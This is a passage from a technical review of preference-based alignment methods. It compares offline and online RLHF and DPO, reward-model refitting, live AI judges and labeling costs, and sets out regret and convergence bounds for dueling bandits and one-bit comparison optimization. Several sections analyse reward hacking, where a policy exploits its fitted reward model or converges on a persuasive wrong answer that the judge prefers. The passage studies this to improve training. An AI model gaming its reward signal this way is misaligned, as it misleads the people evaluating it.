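| Standard RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO with a KL penalty measured on samples | No | Yes | No |
| RLHF with regular refitting of the reward model | Yes | Yes | Some of them |
| DPO with a live judge | No | Yes | All of them |

### How the judge catches an overrated answer

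*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally distinguishes offline from online learning. An offline learner fits a reward once to a fixed log of judgments on the reference policy's answers. In each round, an online learner draws answers from the current policy, gets the judge's verdict, refits the reward to everything collected so far, and derives the next policy from it. The fitted reward therefore influences which answers the judge sees next.

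In the invented example from earlier, suppose the reference policy gives the unfamiliar answer D 1% of the time and splits the rest among A, B and C as before. A batch of eight answers then includes D only about 8% of the time. But the reward model wrongly gives D a score of 1.5, and with β = 0.2 the best policy under the fitted scores gives D about 65% of the time. Almost every batch from that policy includes D, and the judge rejects it 95% of the time against C. Refitting on these judgments lowers D's score to about −2.1, and its probability falls almost to zero.

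Fresh judgments do not help against C, the wrong answer that the judge actually prefers. The same refit raises C's share from 20% to 57%.

Fresh judgments also correct the fit only where it overrates an answer. If it underrates a good answer, the policy rarely produces that answer and the judge has no chance to correct the error. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a review, says that online preference methods in general reveal ranking mistakes that stored pairs don't, but only among answers that the policy gives.

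### Refitting the reward model during training

The first clear evidence came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on robot tasks and video games using comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The standard method collected comparisons throughout training and kept refitting the reward predictor, while one variant collected them all at the start. Each robot run used 700 labels and each Atari run about 5,500, so the two methods differed in when the labels arrived but hardly in their number. A program that read the true reward supplied the labels, which rules out judge error.

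The reward predictors fitted only to early behavior did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behavior had moved away from the clips used to fit the predictor.

Five years later, Anthropic applied the same idea to a 52-billion-parameter language model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week on new comparisons, which crowdworkers made while talking to the latest models. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, the team deployed several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied.

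Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of two policies. The first used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The second used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: the early models, models whose answers a reward model had filtered, and the weekly online models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test shows that the newer data were more useful, though perhaps partly because they contained better answers. The newer data also came from earlier policies, not from the one being trained.

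Refitting the reward model gets harder as the policy improves. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out judgments on the early models' answers, 70% on the filtered answers and 67% on the online models' answers. Good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones. Even with weekly updates, the crowdworkers' ratings did not rise as much as the reward models predicted.

### Asking a live judge

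Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used fresh judgments without a separate reward model. At each step, a small policy, PaLM 2-XS, wrote two answers to a prompt. A much larger language model, PaLM 2-L, judged the pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first position, and the policy took a DPO step on the result. Online DPO still has an implicit reward, but that reward is now shaped by judgments of the current policy's own answers.

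Human raters preferred online DPO's Reddit summaries to offline DPO's 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8% of the time; the rest were ties. The figures were 59% to 20% for helpfulness and 60% to 4% for harmlessness. Gemini Pro, which wasn't used in training, compared each policy's summaries with the starting model's. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. The online policy wrote much longer answers, which raters often favor, but it also scored higher than the others among answers of similar length.

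This comparison changed the judge as well as the timing, since offline DPO learned from stored human judgments. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of Gemini Pro's comparisons. It won 47% with a medium-sized judge and only 36% with a judge the same size as the policy, so fresh judgments from a weak judge worked no better than stored judgments from people. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* raises a similar doubt about AI feedback in general, attributing nearly all the gains to critics that were stronger than the models that wrote the original training examples.

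In a less prominent but more informative control, Guo and colleagues fitted a reward model to PaLM 2-L's judgments, then ran online DPO with this fixed model picking the winners. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against one trained with PaLM 2-L picking the winners directly. Both runs used the same loss, sampled from the current policy, and relied ultimately on PaLM 2-L's judgments, so most of the difference should come from the reward model's errors in fitting those judgments. But Guo and colleagues never refitted the reward model during training, which they thought would complicate the process too much, so the result doesn't show whether using PaLM 2-L directly would also beat a reward model that was kept up to date.

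Later studies mostly support using fresh data. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three chat benchmarks, and methods with online feedback clearly beat purely offline ones. The paper's own method, MetaAPO, mixes stored and new data. It outperformed online DPO with 58% as many newly generated and judged samples, which suggests that many fresh judgments are redundant. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. On-policy pairs were not always better, and the paper proposes that a model must learn from outside preferences before it benefits from refining its own answers. The method in *Direct Advantage Regression* uses a live judge to score answers instead of comparing them, and it outperformed both Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF.

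### Fresh samples without fresh judgments

Some of the advantage of online training doesn't come from the judge. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. (The lead author, Yunhao Tang, is not the Tang of the ranking oracle mentioned earlier.) They used a gold model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets, then trained an offline policy on these pairs with the IPO loss. For the online version, they fitted a proxy with 770 million parameters to the same pairs and had it judge the policy's own new answers. The gold model labeled no further pairs in either case.

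Both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. But online training generally reached a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues tuned only the offline runs extensively. So when only stored judgments were available, training with a separate model worked better than training without one. The proxy predicted the gold model's labels for new answers more accurately than the trained policies' implicit rewards did. Its accuracy still fell as the policy drifted, which helps explain the eventual decline.

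Tang and colleagues then saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This policy saw the same answers and verdicts as the online policy, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Apparently, judgments can be slightly out of date but need to follow the policy's progress roughly in order. However, shuffled data came close to online performance on one chat dataset, and matched it more generally when the policy was trained simply to imitate the winning answers.

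Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by coverage, the extent to which the data include the answers a policy might give. They measure it by the largest ratio C between a policy's probability of giving an answer and the reference policy's. If the fitted reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

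C · √ε

The two methods need different values of C. For DPO, C has to hold for every policy, because DPO can drift to answers outside the data, as in the earlier three-answer example. Standard RLHF penalizes such drift. If its reward model's scores stay within ±R, the KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, so C has to hold only for policies within that limit.

This restriction is weak at realistic settings. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. A policy that always gives an answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy has a divergence of only about 14 nats, but its C is a million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can be very large even when the KL divergence is bounded. Their theory also takes the accuracy of the fit as given, so it can't explain why the order of the same pairs mattered in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

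The theory led Song and colleagues to improve DPO with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty measured on new samples that need no judging. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The 2026 version of ComPO, in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, uses unjudged samples in a similar way. Such a penalty discourages answer D because it is unusual, and would discourage an unusual good answer just as strongly.

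### Giving both methods the same judgments

To find out whether dropping the reward model helps, an experiment would have to give two policies the same number of fresh judgments from the same judge. One policy would train on them directly, and the other against a reward model repeatedly refitted to them. None of the experiments above did this. Guo and colleagues froze their reward model, Tang and colleagues' proxy received no new judgments, and the other two groups did not include a direct method.

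The nearest approach is in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models served as the expert judges, writing detailed feedback and then giving a score. In the direct runs, training the policy on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 samples raised its average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. In the other runs, a proxy based on the policy model supplied the rewards, and Ye and Benton regularly fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's grading of new answers.

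The refitted proxies matched direct training while using far fewer expert grades. For stories, a proxy that started with 20,000 grades and received 10,000 more every 800 steps recovered the whole gain with a third as many grades as the direct run. Starting with 3,000 grades and adding 1,500 every 500 steps recovered about 80% of the gain. For experiment plans, refitting recovered the full gain with a tenth as many grades as direct training. Training against a proxy that was never refitted recovered only 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans.

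This is good evidence for refitting, but weaker evidence for ordinary reward models. The successful proxies learned from the expert's written reasoning, which the direct runs ignored. When Ye and Benton fitted a story proxy to the scores alone, with as much data as the 20,000-grade version, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps of every refit. A pairwise judgment normally contains even less information than a score. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. In direct training, the policy's answers eventually lost their variety, and they had to choose a stopping point by hand.

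These experiments therefore don't settle whether direct training or a refitted reward model is better at equal labeling cost, but Ye and Benton's results make it hard to argue that the reward model is always the weaker choice.

### What a fitted model is good for

A live judge's verdict normally improves the policy once, on the pair judged. A reward model trained on that verdict can use it to score thousands of similar answers. Fitting a reward model also averages out some of the noise in individual judgments, which helps when labelers often disagree. To get this benefit, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) fits a preference model and trains the policy on its predicted probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts.

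An ensemble of reward models, each fitted to a different sample of the data, can also show where the fit is unreliable. If three models score D at 1.5, −0.5 and −1.9, and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the wide spread for D shows that its scores are unreliable. A developer can train on the lowest of the three scores, which removes the incentive to produce D, or send D to the judge. The models agree about C because they were fitted to the judge's comparisons of C with other answers, so the ensemble doesn't detect the judge's errors. It can also miss fit errors that all the models share, such as scoring longer answers too highly.

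Christiano and colleagues used ensembles of three reward predictors and sent the judge the clips on which the predictions varied most. They had expected this variation to be a crude measure of how much a label would improve the predictor, and in some tasks choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

With reward models, it is also possible to check for reward hacking without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The disagreement showed that the policy was exploiting the particular model it was trained against. This check can't be used with a live judge, because there is no fitted model to compare.

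A reward model goes out of date, and the policy can exploit it before the next refit. Ye and Benton found the damage from such exploitation hard to reverse. In the experiments where they adjusted only the proxy's instructions, they used most of their expert grades to choose between proxies and check for overoptimization.

### The labeling bill

A modest training run might last 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. That makes 76,800 answers in 9,600 groups of eight. Comparing every pair within a group takes 28 judgments, while splitting the group into four pairs takes 4. A reward model might instead need 10,000 judgments, with 6,000 before training and 1,000 at each of four refits, and could then score all 76,800 answers itself. If a person needs one minute per comparison and earns $20 an hour, the costs are:

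| Arrangement | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live judge, every pair in each group | 268,800 | 4,480 | $89,600 |
| Live judge, four pairs per group | 38,400 | 640 | $12,800 |
| Refitted reward model | 10,000 | 167 | about $3,300 |

The 10,000 is an assumption, and a harder task could need many more. But longer runs widen the gap, because the live judge has to make new judgments at every step. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before their policy's behavior visibly changed. At a minute each, that would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues had people label less than 1% of their agents' behavior. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36, since their clips took only seconds to compare.

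An AI judge needs 76,800 calls to judge four pairs per group in both orders. At 1,500 tokens per call and $1 per million tokens, this costs about $115, and judging every pair costs only about $800. At these prices, there is little reason to fit a reward model just to save on labels. However, if the AI judge is standing in for people, its disagreements with them are errors that buying more verdicts won't remove.

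## What dueling bandit regret bounds guarantee

According to premise 3, comparisons carry enough information to optimize on. This is hard to prove for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible answers. The proof is easier when the options form a short list, or when a few known features describe them. Researchers have studied those cases since 2009 under the name "dueling bandits".

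In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a gambler faces K machines with unknown average payouts and tries to find the best one while playing. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner never sees a payout. Each round, it picks two of the K options, possibly the same one twice, and gets one noisy judgment of which is better. An early application was in search engines, where the options were methods of ranking web pages. Two methods each supplied part of a results page, and the user's clicks determined which method won.

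A dueling bandit learner receives new pairwise judgments from a judge as it learns, and it doesn't need a reward model. The usual measure of success is regret, the total shortfall of the learner's choices compared with always making the best choice. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

### Four definitions of the winner

With only pairwise verdicts to go on, "best" can mean several things.

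| Winner | Definition | Does one always exist? | Regret in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | No | How far above 50% its win rate against the two chosen options is, on average |
| Borda | Has the highest average chance of beating a random opponent | Yes, though there may be ties | The average shortfall of the two options' chances against a random opponent |
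| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | Yes, though there may be ties | The average shortfall in the share of rivals beaten |
| von Neumann | A random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any rival | Yes | How far above 50% the strongest rival's win rate against the learner's mixture is |

These definitions can pick out different winners. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 90% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y is the Borda winner, because it beats a random opponent 67.5% of the time and X only 55%. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner because users would choose it over the Borda winner if they saw both. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, reply that the Borda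 winner always exists and is less sensitive to estimation errors. They cite a web search dataset that has no Condorcet winner. The lack of a Condorcet winner may be uncommon, though. Zoghi and colleagues looked at subsets of a set of 64 ranking methods and found that more than 97% had a Condorcet winner at every subset size.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) does not assume that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons, and still obtains regret that grows only linearly with K, the number of options. Self-play methods for language models aim for the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time on average against any option.

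### How one algorithm finds the Condorcet winner

The algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), keeps a table of wins and losses. For each pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that option i beats option j:

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j) / n + √(α ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the two have met, t is the current round, and α is a setting slightly above 1/2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pair meets more often. Each round has three steps:

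1. Set aside every option whose optimistic estimate against some rival is below 50%, and pick a champion at random from the rest.
2. Pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion. The champion can be its own challenger, with an estimate of exactly 50%.
3. Ask for a verdict and update the table.

In the earlier invented example, the judge prefers the wrong answer C to the correct answer A 60% of the time. With α = 0.51, as in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments, and t = 10,000, the bonus after 100 comparisons of A and C is about 0.22. A's estimated win rate against C, including the bonus, is then 62%, so A could still be the winner. After about 470 comparisons the bonus falls below 0.1, and the algorithm drops A. Once it has dropped B too, it compares C with itself, which adds no regret and provides no information. The bonuses rise slowly as t grows,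 so the algorithm occasionally tries A and B again.

The usual regret bound follows from the same arithmetic. An option's gap, Δ, is the amount by which the winner's chance of beating it exceeds 50%. Ruling the option out takes about (log T)/Δ² comparisons, and each one adds regret proportional to Δ. The option therefore adds about (log T)/Δ regret in total, so options nearly as good as the winner add the most.

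### Bounds for a list of options

Summing this over K options gives regret of order K log T/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap. An early algorithm achieved this bound, but only for preferences that ranked all the options consistently and met further conditions that often fail in practice. RUCB requires only that a Condorcet winner exists, but its bound sums a term over every pair of options, so it can grow with K².

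*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) assumes only fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, and proves a regret bound that sums a term of order (log T)/Δ over the losing options. This matches the known lower bound up to a constant. Without fitting any scores, the method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy picks one of the two options to compare and counts a loss whenever the other copy's option wins.

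With the constants from Akash and colleagues, the total regret for answers A, B and C over a million rounds is at most about 4,100, compared with 100,000 for choosing at random.

The same method works when preferences change arbitrarily from round to round (the adversarial case). Its regret, measured against the best single option in hindsight, grows as √(KT), and Akash and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Under the Borda definition, the adversarial rate is worse, at K^(1/3) T^(2/3), because estimating Borda scores requires the learner to keep comparing options with random and often poor opponents.

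*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) extends the adversarial Borda case to interactions with several steps. In the paper's example, a recommendation page shows a user two items, and the pair affects what the user wants next. For H steps, S possible situations and K options, the best achievable regret grows as (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T now counts whole interactions. This is H^(1/3) times the rate for pairs that have no effect on the next step, because an informative comparison can leave the learner in a worse position for the remaining steps.

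For short lists, then, premise 3 is true, and premise 2 can also be true. But these bounds all grow with K, the number of options, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 different ten-word answers.

### Bounds for options with known features

Contextual dueling bandits assume a structure for the preferences so that the regret bound does not depend on the number of possible answers. In the simplest version, d known features describe each prompt and answer, an answer's score is a weighted sum of those features, and the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner has to find only d weights, and regret grows as d√T over T rounds. With 1,000 features, d√T still averages more than one unit per round until T reaches a million.

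The learner finds the weights by fitting them to all the verdicts so far, which means it fits a reward model and refits it every round. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the weighted sum with a neural network trained on the usual reward-model loss. For each prompt, their method picks the answer with the highest fitted score, then picks a second answer based on its score plus a bonus for differing from the first in ways the data have not covered. They prove that the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks as √(d/T), where d is now an effective number of dimensions. So these guarantees for large sets of answers support premise 3, but the methods they apply to violate premise 2.

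Plain on-policy judgments rarely correct a model that underrates a good answer. The exploration bonus addresses this by making the bandit algorithm try any answer that could still be the best given the data, which can reveal answers it has underrated. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO has no such bonus.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove more generally that a wide range of preference problems can be turned into ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards by putting an interface between the learning algorithm and the judge. The interface stores one fixed reference answer and a set of reward functions that fit the verdicts so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new answer, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without using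 the judge. If they don't, it has the judge compare the two answers many times, converts the win rate into a difference in reward, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

With this interface, the algorithm needs no more samples than it would with the true rewards. The number of questions for the judge depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions and the required accuracy, not on the number of training samples. Wang, Liu and Jin point out that having the judge assess every sample would also force training to pause for verdicts.

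The proof of the regret bound assumes that the probability of each verdict depends on the true rewards through a known formula, such as the logistic function, and that the formula is nowhere too flat. Without these conditions, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even if the judge always picks the better outcome, because such a judge reveals the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose one policy always leads to a middling outcome, while another leads to a good or a bad one with equal chance. The order of the three outcomes doesn't determine which policy is better on average, but noisy verdicts can, because they split more evenly when two outcomes are closer in reward.

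Very uneven comparisons carry little information for a similar reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. If one answer scores 10 points more than another, it loses about one comparison in 22,000, so a learner would need a great many comparisons to tell this gap from a gap of 12. Earlier regret bounds included a factor for the worst case that multiplies the regret and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. At a gap of 10, that factor is also about 22,000. The guarantee for χPO had a similar weakness.

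Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, removed the exponential factor from the main term for scores that are weighted sums. Zhang, Li and colleagues did the same for any known class of reward functions that includes the true one. Their algorithm compares the answer with the highest fitted score to one that could plausibly be better, so as training goes on, most comparisons are between strong answers. The exponential factor remains only in a term that grows logarithmically with T.

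### What the regret measures

All of these bounds measure success by the judge's own preferences. In the invented example, C beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, so it is both the Condorcet and the Copeland winner. It beats a random opponent 65% of the time, which makes it the Borda winner, and the von Neumann mixture consists entirely of C. Switching to another definition of the winner therefore doesn't help. The Condorcet regret and the loss of true value are as follows:

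| Answer played every time | Judge regret per round | True value lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct and short) | 0.1 | 0 |
| B (correct but padded) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C (wrong but persuasive) | 0 | 1 |

A vanishing regret bound guarantees that the learner will fully exploit the judge's error. A learner that always plays C has no judge regret and loses as much true value as possible. Each pick of A or B adds at least 0.05 to the regret, so the bound of 4,100 for a million rounds allows about 82,000 such picks out of two million. At least about 96% of the picks must therefore be C, which loses at least about 0.96 units of true value per round. A learner that kept choosing at random would lose only 0.4 units per round, though its judge regret would keep growing.

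The guarantee helps much more with fit error. The reward model overrated answer D, but D loses to C 95% of the time when the judge compares them directly. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives a formula for the number of comparisons a consistently good learner needs to rule out an option by comparing it with a better one. Over a million rounds, the learner needs about 28 comparisons with C to rule out D, whereas ruling out A, the correct answer, takes about 690 comparisons.

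The adversarial bounds don't guarantee that the algorithm will choose A either. They allow preferences to change at any time, but regret still depends on those preferences, so a judge who prefers C in every round is an easy case.

*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers both kinds of regret. In each round, the learner sees a verdict on a pair and a noisy reward for a single option. The paper assumes that the option with the higher average reward in any pair also wins more than half of their duels, so both kinds of regret have the same best option. This assumption states premise 4 formally, and C violates it. One of the paper's algorithms would probably still choose A, because it eliminates an option as soon as either kind of feedback shows it to be inferior. The true values of A and C differ by 1, while the judge's preference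 for C is only 10 points above an even split, so the rewards would eliminate C long before the duels eliminated A. However, this requires observing true rewards, and developers who could do that so easily would have little need for a judge.

### When some verdicts are corrupted

Some dueling bandit papers distinguish the verdicts from what people want. They assume that an adversary corrupts some verdicts, and they measure regret against the uncorrupted preferences.

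Di and colleagues study a version in which the adversary sees the two chosen options and the original verdict, and can reverse up to F verdicts in total. Their algorithm fits a weighted sum of features as before, but gives less weight to unfamiliar kinds of comparison, where a single reversed verdict could do the most damage. Its regret is of order d√T + dF. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to the number of reversals.

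The algorithm needs an upper limit on F, the number of reversed verdicts, in advance. Setting the limit at about √T, where T is the number of rounds, adds almost no regret when all the verdicts are honest. For a million rounds, that limit covers about 1,000 reversals, or 0.1% of the verdicts. If there are more reversals than the limit allows, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret can grow in proportion to T. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can be nearly optimal with honest verdicts and also withstand many more than √T reversals.

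A judge with a constant bias soon exceeds a limit of, say, 1,000 reversed verdicts. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A to C 60% of the time, but the actual judge prefers C 60% of the time. The bias then reverses a third of A's wins, or 20% of all verdicts on the pair. An ordinary learner settles on C after a few hundred comparisons, so it receives few reversed verdicts. A robust learner gives those verdicts less weight and keeps comparing A with C, so it receives more of them. After about 5,000 comparisons it has received 1,000 reversed verdicts, and its guarantee no longer applies.

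The newest bounds have the same limitation. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) allows verdicts to arrive late and some features, such as the temperature of a delivered meal, to stay hidden until after the choice. Its regret bound has separate terms for delays and reversed verdicts, and the term for reversed verdicts is still proportional to their number.

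Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, consider a more forgiving case, in which the judge improves with practice. The error in round t is at most proportional to t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1, and it shifts the judge's sense of how much better one option is without reversing verdicts outright. For options that vary continuously, they prove that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. One of their algorithms comes close to this rate. With ρ = 0.5, the errors fade fast enough to leave the usual √T rate unchanged. With ρ = 0.75, T^ρ is about 32 times √T after a million rounds. With ρ = 1, the error need not fade at all, and regret can grow in proportion to T.

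People may well learn to judge better, but a fixed AI judge doesn't learn from the comparisons it makes, so any bias it has falls under the case ρ = 1. A better algorithm can't correct this bias, because the learner receives only the verdicts, and a judge that wrongly prefers C produces verdicts with the same statistics as one that rightly prefers it by the same margin.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

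Another possible safeguard is to require the learner to perform nearly as well as a baseline policy that people already trust. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) gives each answer a score equal to its chance of beating the best available answer, so no score exceeds 50%. At every point in training, the total score of the better answer in each pair must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total, where α is the tolerated loss.

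The algorithm for scores that are weighted sums of features keeps a running safety budget. It picks the most informative pair of promising answers but shows them only if the budget would stay above zero even on a pessimistic estimate. Otherwise it shows the baseline answer with an informative partner. Pairing the baseline with itself would also be safe, but the result would be random and the learner would learn nothing from it. With high probability the algorithm satisfies the safety constraint throughout, and its regret is of order d√T plus an amount that doesn't grow with T.

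Suppose the trusted baseline always gives answer A, and α is 0.1. A beats C 40% of the time, so the learner's average score must stay above 36%. D scores 5% and B scores 30%, so the learner can't show pairs made up of these answers for long. This helps protect against poor answers during exploration. But C scores 50%, so always playing C satisfies the constraint at every value of α, and a learner with vanishing regret still ends up playing C.

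The constraint keeps the learner close to the baseline only in the judge's estimation. RLHF's KL penalty doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, so it limits how often the learner plays C. A baseline constraint on true value would rule out always playing C, but someone would have to measure that value without relying on the judge.

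## What convergence results for one-bit comparisons guarantee

A dueling bandit learner chooses among options that it can list or describe with known features. A language model has billions of continuous parameters, which developers normally adjust using a gradient, a measure of how the training objective changes as each parameter changes. A judge provides only one bit per comparison. Premise 3 is true of language models only if enough of these bits can replace a gradient.

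Several theorems show that optimization using one-bit comparisons can converge, but with a tradeoff. In these theorems, θ stands for the d parameters and f(θ) for a loss, and the judge tends to prefer whichever version has the lower loss.

### From one bit to a direction

Suppose a developer moves the parameters a short distance r in a random direction z. If f is smooth, the cost changes by about r times z · ∇f(θ), where ∇f(θ) is the gradient. Therefore

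sign(f(θ + rz) − f(θ)) ≈ sign(z · ∇f(θ))

The left side is the result of comparing the two versions, and the right side shows whether z points uphill or downhill. Suppose there are two parameters and the gradient is (3, −1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) points uphill, because 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and (−0.6, 0.8) points downhill, because the sum is −2.6. Keeping the uphill direction and reversing the downhill one gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their average, (0.6, 0), is an estimate of the gradient's direction that uses two bits and is off by about 18 degrees.

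With more random directions, the average approaches the gradient's direction. It doesn't reveal the gradient's length, since multiplying the objective by 100 would change no verdict. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 error-free verdicts typically give an estimate about 51 degrees off, and 10,000 reduce the error to about 22 degrees. The number of verdicts needed for a given angle grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need billions of verdicts to estimate one gradient this well. Training can progress with much cruder estimates, but it then needs more and smaller steps.

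The number of comparisons needed falls sharply if only a few parameters matter. SCOBO, a 2022 method that *ComPO* builds on, borrows from one-bit compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from the signs of random measurements. If only about s of the d slopes are large, roughly s log(2d/s) comparisons are enough. For 100 important parameters out of a million, that is about 1,000 comparisons. SCOBO's analysis covers only convex costs, which are shaped like a single bowl.

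The training method signSGD also uses one bit per parameter, but it gets that bit by calculating an ordinary gradient and keeping only the sign of each entry, which saves communication between machines. Its zeroth-order version, which Zhang and Ying list among related work, instead estimates the gradient from numerical values of the objective. Both versions start from scores, so their convergence proofs don't support premise 3.

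Noisy verdicts make it harder to choose the distance r. A smaller r makes the approximation above more accurate but the two versions harder to tell apart. If their objective values differ by 0.01 and the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better version wins only 50.25% of the time. It then takes about 160,000 judgments to establish, at two standard errors, that it is ahead.

### Rates for a single bowl

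The number of comparisons needed to find a function's minimum depends heavily on how the judge handles near ties. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht analyzed this dependence in 2012 for strongly convex functions, which curve upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Their algorithm adjusted the parameters by line search, using repeated comparisons to run a noisy binary search. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) extended the analysis to smooth convex functions in general. Its simpler algorithm compares two versions on opposite sides of the current one, along a random direction, and takes a small step toward the winner.

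Saha and colleagues describe a judge by a number p. When two versions differ in cost by a small amount x, the gap between the better version's chances of winning and losing is roughly proportional to x^p. An error-free judge has p = 0, and a Bradley–Terry judge has p = 1. A judge with p = 3 is close to guessing on near ties. For example, a cost difference of 0.1 might give the better version a 50.05% chance of winning. To bring the cost within ε of its minimum, the algorithm needs at most on the order of ε^(−4p) comparisons, or ε^(−2p) if the cost is strongly convex. A separate argument reduces the first bound for Bradley–Terry judges.

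| Judge | Comparisons, convex cost | Comparisons, strongly convex cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free (p = 0) | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Bradley–Terry (p = 1) | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Nearly guessing on close calls (p = 3) | 1/ε¹² | 1/ε⁶ |

Getting ten times closer to the minimum therefore takes 1,000 times as many comparisons from a Bradley–Terry judge, or 100 times as many if the cost is strongly convex. The rate for strongly convex costs matches Jamieson, Nowak and Recht's lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it in general. The table leaves out the number of parameters, d, which multiplies the bound by d² for a Bradley–Terry judge and a convex cost. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, that bound is about a billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

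Asking for several comparisons at once saves time but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) shows that making m comparisons in parallel cuts the number of rounds by a factor of m, as long as m is no larger than d. Having the judge pick the best of m versions cuts it only by a factor of about log m, so a choice among 1,024 versions is about as useful as ten ordinary comparisons.

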